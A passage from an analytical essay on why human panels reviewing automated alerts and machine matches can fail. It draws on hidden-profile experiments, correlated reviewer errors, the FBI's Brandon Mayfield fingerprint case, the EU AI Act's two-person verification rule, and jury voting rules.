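If each member of a three-person panel independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know has a 66% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. This difference arises even if nobody prefers to talk about shared facts.

| Chance that each person who knows a fact mentions it | Fact one person knows | Fact three people know | Fact five people know |
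|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Enlarging a panel from three to five makes shared facts more likely to come up, but not a fact that only one member knows. Similarly, in the literature that Lu and colleagues reviewed, larger groups typically talked for longer and covered more of the shared information, but not necessarily more of the unique information.

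On the hospital ward, all three private facts would come up less than 3% of the time at *p* = 0.3, but the panel needs only one of them to correctly reject the alert. If the nurse mentions the walk, the doctor and the pharmacist each know two facts against the alert and should lower their estimates to 42%. The nurse still thinks the alert is probably real, but the other two outvote her. At least one private fact would come up 66% of the time, so this panel would be right about two times in three if failing to mention facts were the only problem. The groups in Stasser and Titus's experiment did much worse. Their task was different, but the gap suggests that people also make poor use of the facts they hear.

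The formula also seems to exaggerate the advantage of shared facts. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) recorded which facts came up when teams of three discussed a hidden profile. The teams mentioned 39% of the facts that only one member had. With *p* = 0.39, the formula predicts that they would mention 77% of the shared facts, but they mentioned only 58%. So each person was less likely to bring up a given shared fact than a fact only they had. The researchers had told participants that some of their information was unique, which may have encouraged them to mention it.

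Social rewards may encourage members to repeat what everyone knows. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, group members think more highly of one another's abilities when they exchange shared facts. Experts, leaders and others with high status have less need to prove themselves and mention more unshared information. On a ward, a junior nurse might hesitate to bring up the walk down the corridor, while a senior doctor would readily mention the lung disease.

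Most of these experiments used students who learned invented facts from a sheet of paper. *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality* studied business executives who gathered their own information. They too mentioned facts the group shared more often than facts only one member knew, although the process seemed to differ from the one in the laboratory. Members had more influence if they were "cognitively central", with more of their information in common with the rest of the group. Someone who alone knows why an alert is false is less central in this sense, and so may have less influence.

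### How shared facts shape first opinions

A fact can also influence the group without anyone mentioning it, because it has already shaped what members think. In *The Common Knowledge Effect*, Gigone and Hastie (1993) asked members of three-person groups to judge students' grades in a course from short descriptions, first individually and then together. Information that all three members had before the discussion influenced the group's judgement more than information that only one had, a pattern known as the common knowledge effect.

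Once Gigone and Hastie took the members' individual judgements into account, knowing who had which facts did not improve their prediction of the group's judgement. This suggests that shared facts had more influence on the group because they had changed more members' opinions before the discussion began. The members were unaware of this influence, and the groups' judgements were no more accurate than the average of their members' judgements.

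Simple averaging could give shared information more weight than what one member knows. Suppose a group's estimate is the average of its members' estimates, and a fact changes the estimate of anyone who knows it by *w* points. If *k* of the *n* members know the fact, it changes the group's estimate by *wk* ÷ *n* points. In a group of three, a fact that everyone knows therefore has three times the effect of an equally strong fact that only one person knows.

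Suppose three reviewers would each put the chance that a case is real at 50% without the machine's score. The score raises each reviewer's estimate by 30 points, and a fact that only one reviewer knows lowers that reviewer's estimate by 30. Their estimates are then 80%, 80% and 50%, which average 70%. If all three had known the fact, the average would be 50%.

Discussion may not correct this, because people judge new facts in the light of opinions they already hold. In an experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, people formed a preference from incomplete facts and then read a record of a discussion that contained all the facts. Few switched to the best option, even though nobody pressed them to agree. They rated facts that supported their first preference as better information than facts that opposed it.

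Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues confirmed this in two further experiments in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (2010). They removed features of the earlier experiment that might have explained its result, such as imaginary colleagues who confirmed the misleading facts. They estimated that almost half of all groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if members exchanged every relevant fact.

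This need not be deliberate. Faulmüller and colleagues suggest that people check a fact more carefully when it conflicts with what they believe, and so find more faults in it. The doctor on the ward panel, who already thinks the patient has sepsis, might ask how long the walk was and whether it could have raised the heart rate so much, but never ask similar questions about the white-cell count.

### Is a displayed score an extreme case?

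Each of these effects should give more weight to a score that everyone sees before the meeting. Every member knows the score, so it can shift all their first opinions. It stays on the screen throughout the meeting, so nobody has to remember or mention it, and members will tend to judge later facts by whether they fit it. If the common knowledge effect applies to machine scores, it should be especially strong for a score displayed this way.

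But this is an inference, because Gigone and Hastie's groups judged students' grades from ordinary descriptions, not from a machine-generated score. A score may also summarise dozens of measurements, so it can deserve much more weight than any single observation. A panel that gives it more weight isn't necessarily making a mistake, but it would be wrong to do so simply because more members had seen the score.

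A ward's experience of false alerts is also shared information, and it can outweigh a fact that supports the current alert but is known to only one member. If everyone remembers that the last 20 alerts were false, the one member who has heard from the patient's daughter that her father is unusually confused may not mention it.

Researchers could test the inference directly by showing the same wrong score to one, two or all three members of a panel, then asking each member for a private judgement before the panel discusses the case. If the common knowledge effect applies, the panel's verdict should move further towards the score as more members see it, and the private judgements should account for the difference.

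### AI teammates with all or some of the facts

The closest available evidence comes from the main part of Zercher and colleagues' experiment, in which 215 students in 81 teams chose one of four applicants for a pilot job. Of the 40 facts about the applicants, the 16 shared ones made the best applicant look weak, and each of the other 24 went to only one member.

Some teams could ask questions of Alex, a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, a language model from 2023. In 28 teams of three people, Alex had all 40 facts. In another 28 teams, Alex replaced the third person and had only that person's share of the facts. The researchers did not tell the teams how much Alex knew.

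| | Three people, no AI | Three people, AI with all the facts | Two people, AI with some of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose the best applicant | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Shared facts mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Private facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that followed the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |

The fully informed AI made a large difference. Teams with the partly informed AI also discussed more facts than teams without AI, but they were no better at choosing, and both did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The two AI conditions are not perfectly comparable because one had teams of three people and the other had pairs.

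Participants also trusted the partly informed AI less, rating it 3.21 out of 5 on average, versus 3.47 for the fully informed one. They questioned its answers more than twice as often. Zercher and colleagues think this was because no human teammate could confirm the facts that only the AI had. Their analysis of the videos suggests that these facts surprised people and made them doubt its other claims.

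The teams were right to be wary of the partly informed AI's recommendation, because its share of the facts pointed to the wrong applicant. But those facts were accurate, and the teams needed them. The teams discussed the facts at length, then mostly returned to their initial preferences. Eight of these teams chose the best applicant, and in each of them at least one member had preferred that applicant from the start.

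This result partly counts against treating a displayed score as an extreme case, because most teams with the partly informed AI rejected its recommendation even though everyone could see it. But Alex's recommendation came later than an alert would. Participants had memorised their facts and stated a preference before they consulted it, so it could not have shaped their first opinions. Gigone and Hastie's results suggest that information arriving so late would have less influence.

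The success of the fully informed AI is also ambiguous because its recommendation was correct. A team could choose the best applicant either by weighing the facts or by simply following the AI. The experiment had no AI that seemed equally well informed but recommended the wrong applicant, so its results can't show whether teams used the information well or relied too much on the AI.

Most alert systems are more like the partly informed AI. A sepsis model can read thousands of values from a patient's record, but the walk down the corridor isn't among them unless someone has entered it.

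### Prompting members to share more

A language model can also try to draw out what people know without giving its own opinion. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested this with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Each group had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Five members held 30 facts between them, and each member's own facts made the second-best city look like the best.

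In 70 groups, OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as facilitator. It had no facts about the cities and was instructed to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of the pros and cons. It posted a message every 90 seconds and often addressed quiet members by name. Other groups had a human facilitator, a written reminder to share information, or no help.

Groups with the language model mentioned about 2.9 more facts than groups without help. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the assisted groups, compared with 39% of the unassisted ones. But 23% of the assisted groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of the unassisted ones. That difference could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the plausible range from 23 points worse to about six points better, so a large benefit is unlikely.

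Alsobay and colleagues also worked out which city each group would have chosen if it had added up the pros and cons its members mentioned. By that method, 60% of the unassisted groups and 63% of those with the language model would have chosen the best city. About half the unassisted groups that should have found the answer by counting must therefore have missed it, even though their members had mentioned the information they needed.

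Forgetting can't explain this failure. Stasser and Titus took back the candidate descriptions before their groups met, so members had to rely on memory, but the people choosing a city could read their own facts on the screen throughout. A panel with the patient's file open may therefore have the same problem.

The groups' final choices were also more strongly related to the balance of pros and cons for the city that had looked best at first than to the balance for either of the other cities. The relationship was 86% stronger than for the city that was really best. Alsobay and colleagues cannot tell why, but it is what one would expect if members kept thinking mainly about their first preference.

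No machine gave a verdict in this experiment, so it cannot show how much weight a panel would give to a score. It does weaken the simplest version of the premise, that private facts are outweighed only because nobody mentions them. The nurse may mention the walk down the corridor if prompted, but by then the doctor and the pharmacist may already have decided, partly because of the score, that the patient has sepsis.

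## When a second reviewer is not a second opinion

The fifth premise of the argument for drift is that extra reviewers are not independent. Independence matters because of a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If the members of a group judge independently and are all equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half, then the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and larger groups do better. For example, if each member is right 80% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 90% of the time, in a group of five 94%, and in a group of eleven 99%.

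Two reviewers are independent if, once we know whether an alert is real, learning one reviewer's verdict doesn't help us predict the other's. Independent reviewers still agree often because both are often right, but they make the same mistake only by coincidence.

Suppose two reviewers check a false alert, and either can stop it by spotting the error. Each misses the error with probability *m*. Let *ρ* (rho) be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same errors. The chance that both miss it is

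*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

The first term is the probability that both reviewers would miss the error if they judged independently, and the second is what the correlation adds. The formula follows if the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict in a share *ρ* of cases and judges the rest independently. Both then miss the error with probability *ρm* + (1 − *ρ*)*m*², which is the same expression rearranged.

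The table shows what happens if each reviewer misses 20% of errors. In the last column, everyone repeats the first verdict on a share *ρ* of cases.

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Two reviewers both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches | Ten reviewers all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | almost never |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% |

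At a correlation of 0.5, adding eight reviewers would cut the share of errors that get through from 12% to only 10%. Making the original two reviewers independent would cut it to 4%.

Even reviewers who never communicate are rarely independent in this sense, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose every reviewer catches the easier half of the errors but misses 40% of the harder half. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all errors, and two reviewers both miss 16% of the harder half, or 8% of all errors. The correlation between their misses is 0.25.

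The way a panel works can make matters worse if its members all see the same machine output, know a colleague's verdict, or ease off because someone else is checking too.

### Seeing the same machine output

Face matching is a convenient way to study how a machine's output influences people, because the experimenter knows whether two photographs show the same person. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces to judge. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or from another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite, so the labels were uninformative.

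| Label | Matching pairs called the same | Non-matching pairs called the same | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. Sensitivity is *z*(first column of percentages) − *z*(second column), where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The criterion reflects how much resemblance people require before calling two faces the same, and a lower value means they require less.

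The labels had no detectable effect on how well volunteers distinguished matching from non-matching faces (sensitivity), but they shifted how much resemblance volunteers required to call two faces a match (the criterion). Volunteers apparently examined the faces as well as before, but a label of "same person" made them accept a weaker resemblance. An earlier study had suggested that labels distract people from the faces. If Howard and colleagues are right that labels do not have this effect, telling reviewers to look more carefully may do little good.

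Two reviewers who see the same label can make the same mistake even if neither knows what the other thinks. If each accepts a wrong match 19% of the time without a label and 25% of the time when it is labeled "same person", two reviewers whose errors are otherwise independent would both accept it 3.6% of the time without the label (0.19²) and 6.3% of the time with it (0.25²).

Labels from a computer and from a human had almost the same effect. Switching the label from "different people" to "same person" raised false matches by 8.7 percentage points when the label came from a computer and by 8.3 when it came from a human. Yet 18% of the volunteers asked about other people's ability to identify someone said they did not trust it, compared with 8% of those asked about computers.

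The volunteers were not trained examiners, and nothing depended on their answers. A second experiment found a weaker effect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a photograph of a robber and three candidates whom a face-recognition program had supposedly found. They randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the robber, rating the resemblance at 4.21 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the others. But when asked to identify the robber, they chose the three candidates about equally often.

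A score can therefore change how similar two faces look to someone without changing their decision. More worryingly, 74% of participants picked one of the three candidates, all of whom were presumably innocent.

The order in which a computer lists its results can sway professionals too. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment by Dror and colleagues, who ran computer searches on fingerprints and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top of the list and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was.

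### Seeing a colleague's verdict

Sossavi and colleagues ran a mammography experiment to test whether it matters if radiologists know who made a mark. They also published counts showing how often a second reader repeats a first reader's mistakes. The four second readers each saw images of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The images came with marks from either software or one of five other radiologists, and the second reader made the final decision on each breast. The table covers all 1,760 of these decisions.

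| First reader's mistake | Number | Second reader repeated it | Second reader corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 32 (62%) | 20 (38%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 201 (51%) | 193 (49%) |

The second readers missed 12% of cancers overall. If their errors had been independent, they would have repeated only about six of the first readers' 52 misses. Based on the full counts, the correlation between the two readers' errors is about 0.6 for missed cancers and 0.5 for false alarms, so 0.5 is a realistic figure for a second reader who can see the first one's work.

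Seeing the marks can't explain all of the correlation, because a small, faint cancer is hard for everyone to see. The experiment had no second readers who worked without the marks, so it can't show how much the marks contributed.

The experiment does allow a comparison between following a machine and following a colleague.

| | Cancers detected | Healthy breasts cleared | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
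| Software alone | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Software, then a radiologist | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| One radiologist alone (average) | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| One radiologist, then another | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

The second reader improved accuracy by about seven points when the first reader was the software, but by only half a point when it was a radiologist. This was partly because the software had left more mistakes to correct. But even after Sossavi and colleagues accounted for whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after the software as after a radiologist. Second readers were evidently more willing to overrule the software than a radiologist.

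Reviewers were also more willing to overrule a correct flag from the software than one from a radiologist. Every correct flag they dismissed came from the software, which helps explain why a second reader raised the software's detection rate by less than two points but a radiologist's by six. Human pairs still made better decisions overall because the software raised so many false alarms.

These radiologists were more sceptical of the machine than of their colleagues, whereas Howard's volunteers treated the two alike. The radiologists had read a summary of the software's accuracy and common mistakes before they began, so they had specific reasons to doubt it. Their scepticism also depended on the kind of mistake. They corrected 63% of the software's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses.

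### Easing off because someone else is checking

A second reviewer may also put in less effort. Psychologists call this social loafing, and Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested whether it happens when two people monitor the same machine. In two experiments, participants handled several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system. Some cross-checked alone and others shared the job with a partner. Some of those with partners expected only the team's performance to be evaluated, while the rest expected feedback on their individual performance.

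People who expected only a team evaluation made fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the system's failures. Together, the two partners did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as people working alone, so their teams benefited from the second person.

Loafing can do this damage even when the two people's errors are uncorrelated. Suppose each person catches 80% of errors when working alone but a quarter fewer, or 60%, when working with a partner. Each partner then misses 40%, so both miss 16% (0.4²) if their misses are independent. Two fully attentive partners would have missed 4%, and one attentive person 20%. Loafing has removed most of the benefit of adding a second person, although neither copied the other or knew what the other had found.

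Social loafing might help to explain why Skitka's two-person flight crews made as many errors as people working alone, though her co-pilots also had arithmetic to do. Members of a review panel that records only its joint decision are in a similar position to Cymek's teams without individual feedback. The comparison is imperfect, because reviewers know from the alert which case to examine, while Cymek's participants had to keep checking a system that usually worked.

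### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, terrorist bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries to help identify it. The FBI searched a computerised database of millions of people's fingerprints and got 20 candidates. An examiner compared them with the print and concluded that the fourth-ranked candidate, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, had left it. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of their unit reviewed it and agreed.

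*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, describes what happened next. On 13 April, the FBI learned that Spanish police had compared the prints and found no match. Two days later, before asking the Spanish police for their reasons, the FBI's examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May, a court-appointed independent expert also concluded that the print was his. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

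Four experienced examiners made the same mistake. If each had an independent 1% chance of making it, all four would make it in one of every 100 million cases, on average. The Inspector General examined several reasons their errors might have coincided.

Ten details in the print from Madrid corresponded in position to details in both men's fingerprints, which the Inspector General considered extremely unusual. This similarity confused all four examiners, and it would have made the case hard even for examiners who didn't know one another's conclusions.

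**The search made such a resemblance more likely.** The software looks for the most similar prints in the database. Daoud's were not there, so it returned the closest prints from people who had not left the mark. Suppose only one unrelated print in ten million would look this similar. An examiner who compared the mark with a single suspect's print would almost never see such a close match by coincidence, but a search of ten million unrelated prints would find at least one about 63% of the time.

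Some members of an international panel of experts convened by the FBI thought the examiners had also trusted the search too much. The Inspector General disagreed. The software had proposed 20 people without singling out Mayfield, and the first examiner had run searches on at least seven other prints from the case without declaring a match. On this view, the search misled the examiners by turning up a deceptively similar print, rather than by giving them a verdict to defer to. Any alert system could mislead reviewers in a similar way, because the harmless cases it flags are the ones that look most like real ones.

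Once the examiners had noticed the real similarities between Mayfield's print and the mark, they began to find others in blurred parts of the mark because his print had led them to expect more there. The FBI counted 15 matching details, but five of these corresponded to nothing on Daoud's finger. The upper left of the mark plainly didn't match Mayfield's print, but the examiners attributed this to a separate touch, perhaps by someone else. The Inspector General concluded that a more rigorous examination could have prevented the error despite the resemblance.

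**The verifiers knew the first verdict.** Some of the international experts called the verification "tainted", and several said that "to disagree was not an expected response". The Inspector General did not find enough evidence that this had contributed to the error. The second examiner had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, and colleagues said he wouldn't let another examiner's conclusion sway him. But he declined to be interviewed and had left no notes on his reasoning. The unit head admitted that his high regard for the other two examiners had biased his review. No rule required him to verify the match, though, and he had not carried out a full examination.

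The Inspector General gave weight to the court's expert, who had no reason to fear contradicting colleagues at the FBI but made the same mistake. His error is good evidence that normative influence was not the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence against informational influence, because the court had asked him to review an FBI identification, so he knew the FBI's verdict.

The laboratory's history doesn't settle the matter either. The unit had made thousands of identifications, but its head had never needed to resolve a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since taking the job in 2001. The first examiners may have been so careful that there was nothing to correct, or the verifiers may have hardly ever challenged a colleague.

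By the time the Spanish police disagreed, the examiners had also learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. The unit head conceded that the laboratory might have looked again more sceptically if the suspect had not had such a background. The Inspector General blamed the failure to reconsider mainly on the resemblance between the fingerprints and the laboratory's overconfidence in its examiners, but concluded that Mayfield's background had probably contributed.

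### What the FBI changed

By 2006, the FBI Laboratory had agreed to adopt many recommendations from its own review teams. Examiners would record the similarities and differences they found, and verifiers would document their examinations in the same way. One verification in each laboratory report would be blind. The verifier would receive a package that usually contained the two matching prints mixed with decoys. Up to a tenth of the packages would contain no match, so the verifier could not assume that a colleague had already found one.

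The DOJ Office of the Inspector General supported these changes but thought they didn't go far enough. If only the first verification in a report was blind, verifiers would know which one was the test and might relax for the rest. The office recommended mixing false matches into a small share of all verifications. It also wanted examiners to record what they could see in a mark before making a detailed comparison with a suspect's print, so that they couldn't later mistake an expected detail for one they had found.

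The review teams had also proposed a formal process for resolving conflicts when a verifier refuses to confirm a match. The Inspector General warned that a verifier might be "talked into" agreeing, especially if the alternative was an official finding that the verifier was wrong. The Inspector General suggested that new examiners could start over instead.

### What "separately" means in the EU AI Act

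European law will soon require a second reviewer for some automated matches. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a street camera with a list of wanted people. It doesn't cover systems that only confirm someone's claimed identity, such as a passport gate. Nobody may act on a match from a covered system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

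The Act doesn't define "separately", and the word could demand more or less independence:

- Two people must each confirm the match, even if the second merely approves what the first has done.
- Each must compare the images personally, though the second may know the first one's conclusion.
- Each must compare them without knowing what the other concluded.

The first reading makes "separately" almost redundant, since the rule already calls for two people. The introductory notes to the Act, which help courts to interpret it, point to a fairly light procedure. They state that the two people may work for the same organisation, that one of them may be the system's operator, and that it could be enough for the system to log their verifications automatically. The notes leave the strictest reading open but do not require the second person to work blind. The second reading therefore seems the most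 natural, although a court could disagree.

Under that reading, a procedure like the FBI's in 2004 could comply. Two qualified examiners each compared Mayfield's print with the mark, and the second knew the first examiner's verdict. Even under the strictest reading, reviewers would still know the machine's verdict, because they have to verify a match that the system has already proposed.

The rates from Howard and colleagues' experiment give a rough idea of how much the choice of reading matters. The volunteers were judging difficult pairs labelled "same person", so trained staff may do better.

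| | Wrong matches confirmed | Correct matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 25% | 72% |
| Two reviewers, correlation 0.5 | 16% | 62% |
| Two independent reviewers | 6% | 52% |

Because both people must confirm a match, either can block it. When they judge independently, they are much less likely to confirm a wrong match, but they also reject more correct ones. A private company that wants to exclude known shoplifters may accept those missed matches more easily than a police force looking for a missing child.

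The Act allows an exception to the two-person rule for some of the authorities most likely to use these systems. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Other parts of the Act still forbid police to take a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a match, but they don't require a second human reviewer. Where the exemption applies, a wrong match could therefore lead to an arrest after only one person has checked it.

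The rule does not yet apply to anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market or in use by then will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

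## Voting rules, burdens of proof and split panels

If a three-person panel must agree unanimously before it acts on an alert, one member who thinks the alert is false can block action. Under majority rule, that member has to persuade one colleague. If any member can escalate a case alone, for example by calling the police or starting treatment, the doubter has to persuade both colleagues. A voting rule can let a lone member who doubts an alert decide the outcome, or a lone member who believes it, but not both.

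### One panel under three rules

Suppose each reviewer would escalate 80% of real cases and 30% of false ones, like Ana, Ben and Carla in the earlier example, and that their errors are independent. If all three must agree to escalate, the panel escalates a false alert only when all three are wrong (0.3³, or 2.7%). If any one of them can escalate, the panel misses a real case only when all three reviewers do (0.2³, or 0.8%). The table applies the same reasoning to the earlier 585 alerts, of which 90 are real and 495 false.

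| Who must agree to escalate | False alerts escalated | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 30% (149) | 20% (18) |
| All three members | 2.7% (13) | 48.8% (44) |
| Any two of the three | 21.6% (107) | 10.4% (9) |
| Any one of the three | 65.7% (325) | 0.8% (1) |

Majority rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer. Requiring unanimity to escalate nearly eliminates false escalations but greatly increases missed cases, and letting any one member escalate does the reverse. With these figures, unanimity does the least harm overall if missing a real case is less than about 2.7 times as bad as escalating a false one. Majority rule is best between about 2.7 and 25 times, and letting any one member escalate is best above that. Both cut-offs rise if real cases are rarer.

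These rules differ only in how they handle split panels, but the three reviewers would initially agree on only about 230 of the 585 alerts. If the panel needed unanimity both to escalate and to dismiss, and nobody changed their mind, the other 355 cases would go to the default outcome, which is whatever happens when a panel can't agree or does nothing. The results would match the "all three members" row if the default were dismissal, and the "any one" row if it were escalation. If a hospital tells its staff to reach consensus without saying what happens when they don't, it could escalate 13 false alerts or 325, depending on the default.

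The voting rule matters less when panel members copy one another. If everyone repeats the first member's verdict on half of the cases, the share of false alerts the panel escalates ranges only from 16% when the vote must be unanimous to 48% when any one member can escalate.

Discussion can also weaken a unanimity rule, because members may change their votes. If a lone objector gives way half the time, the panel lets through 12% of false alerts instead of 2.7%. If the objector always gives way, unanimity produces the same results as majority rule.

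### How juries behave under different rules

Jury research studies groups that discuss a case before the final vote. Unanimity was settled law for English juries by the late fourteenth century, according to *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (2005), but American courts have relaxed the rule for many civil trials. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington compared 12-person mock juries that judged the same murder trial but needed 12, 10 or 8 votes for a verdict.

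Juries that needed fewer votes finished sooner. Devine and colleagues' review of this and similar experiments reports that juries that didn't have to be unanimous also polled their members less often and reached a verdict more often. They tended to stop deliberating once they had enough votes, so someone on the losing side of an 8–4 split could lose the chance to change anyone's mind. Jurors who had to be unanimous were more satisfied and more confident that their verdict was right, and one study found that they disagreed more and shared more information.

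The effects on verdicts were much smaller than one would expect from the table. It counts first opinions as final votes, but many jurors in a minority eventually join the majority. Devine and colleagues think the voting rule may make a consistent difference only when the evidence is neither very weak nor very strong.

Some panel members may go along with the majority because they don't want to be the reason the group fails to decide. Davenport and Winet (2022), in *Pivotal voting*, give the example of a jury that needs ten votes for a verdict and has nine for conviction and two for acquittal. The last juror caneither convict, which produces a verdict, or acquit, which deadlocks the jury. They found that people in this position were more likely to vote for punishment, both in Louisiana court records and in experiments, and they distinguish this effect from ordinary conformity. Other people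 also held someone who blocked a decision more responsible for the outcome than someone who went along with the majority.

A judge can add to this pressure with what American lawyers call a "dynamite charge", an instruction that urges deadlocked jurors to reconsider. In an experiment by Smith and Kassin that Devine and colleagues describe, evenly divided mock juries that heard this instruction deliberated for less time and deadlocked less often. A review panel's chair might have a similar effect by saying "we need an answer by noon".

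Hastie, Penrod and Pennington also looked at how juries began deliberating. In 28% of them, jurors voted straight away and then organised the discussion around the possible verdicts (verdict-driven deliberation). In 35%, they went through the evidence first and voted only after a long discussion (evidence-driven deliberation). The other 38% mixed the two. A later study of mock juries found an even split between the two approaches.

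A panel that meets because of an alert probably becomes verdict-driven easily, since the machine has already proposed a verdict. Asking "What has changed since this morning?" rather than "Is this alert real?" encourages members to share facts instead of taking sides. However, Devine and colleagues found too little research on the evidence-driven style to draw firm conclusions about its effects, so it is too early to say that it leads to better decisions.

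### The advantage of arguing for acquittal

In the six-person juries described earlier, a 4–2 majority for acquittal won more often than a 4–2 majority for conviction. Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr (1988) had found the same gap in 12 pooled studies, nearly all of mock juries. Two-thirds majorities for acquittal won 94% of the time, compared with 67% for conviction, and evenly split juries tended to acquit or deadlock. In the larger set of studies that Devine and colleagues pooled, 38 twelve-person juries started at 6–6. Nine convicted, 15 acquitted and 14 reached no verdict. Psychologists call this advantage for acquittal the leniency effect.

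The leniency effect depends on the standard of proof, though its name suggests that jurors are soft-hearted. MacCoun and Kerr also ran an experiment in which some mock jurors had to be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, while others only had to find guilt more likely than innocence, as in most civil trials. Acquittal had the advantage under the criminal standard but not under the civil one.

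Simple averaging would produce the same pattern. Suppose "beyond reasonable doubt" means at least 90% sure, and jurors settle on the average of their estimates. Jurors who favour conviction can be at most 10 points above the threshold, while those who favour acquittal can be up to 90 points below it. If half the jurors are 95% sure of guilt and half are 70% sure, the average is 82.5% and they acquit. With a threshold of 50%, jurors on either side can be up to 50 points away from it.

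Studies of real juries have given mixed results. Kalven and Zeisel found that five of ten evenly split juries convicted, and a later field study found that 71% of 24 did. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, argue that the way such studies coded their data may hide leniency. After correcting three of them, they found that acquittal did have an advantage, though a smaller one than in mock juries. They suggest the advantage is smaller because experimenters choose finely balanced cases, while the evidence in real trials more often clearly favours one side. They also note that if real juries showed no leniency effect at all, it would be doubtful that they were following the reasonable doubt standard.

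A review panel usually has no judge to tell it how sure it must be, so members may apply different standards without realising it. They then appear to disagree about the case when they actually disagree about how much evidence it takes to act. Someone who doubts an alert has to prove it false if the panel expects that proof before dismissing it, but only has to point out missing evidence if the panel expects proof that the alert is real before escalating it. A written standard, such as "treat if the chance of sepsis is above 10%", would settle in advance who has to prove what.

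### When unanimity could convict the innocent

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that requiring a unanimous verdict can make it more likely that an innocent defendant is convicted, if jurors think strategically. Under unanimity, one juror's vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote guilty. A juror who wants the right result should therefore assume that they will, and treat their agreement as evidence of guilt. That evidence may outweigh the juror's own doubts. But if every juror reasons this way, each of them votes guilty too readily, and a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence of guilt than it seems.

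For example, suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, each juror independently forms an impression that is right 70% of the time, and jurors want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than innocence. In a jury of three, two impressions of guilt and one of innocence imply a 70% chance of guilt. If the other two vote according to their impressions, the third should vote guilty despite having an impression of innocence.

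Jurors can't all ignore their impressions, however, because their votes would then carry no information and each would do better to follow their own impression again. In the model's equilibrium, jurors with an impression of innocence vote guilty with some probability *s* that makes both votes equally attractive to them. A juror then votes guilty with probability 0.7 + 0.3*s* if the defendant is guilty and 0.3 + 0.7*s* if the defendant is innocent. For a jury of *n*, *s* must satisfy

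0.3(0.7 + 0.3*s*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.7(0.3 + 0.7*s*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The left side is the probability, given a guilty defendant, that one juror has an impression of innocence and all the others vote guilty. The right side is the same probability given an innocent defendant. The solution is about 0.31 for three jurors and 0.65 for six.

| Jury and rule | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants not convicted |
|---|---|---|
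| Three, unanimity, jurors vote as they see it | 3% | 66% |
| Three, unanimity, jurors vote strategically | 14% | 50% |
| Three, majority | 22% | 22% |
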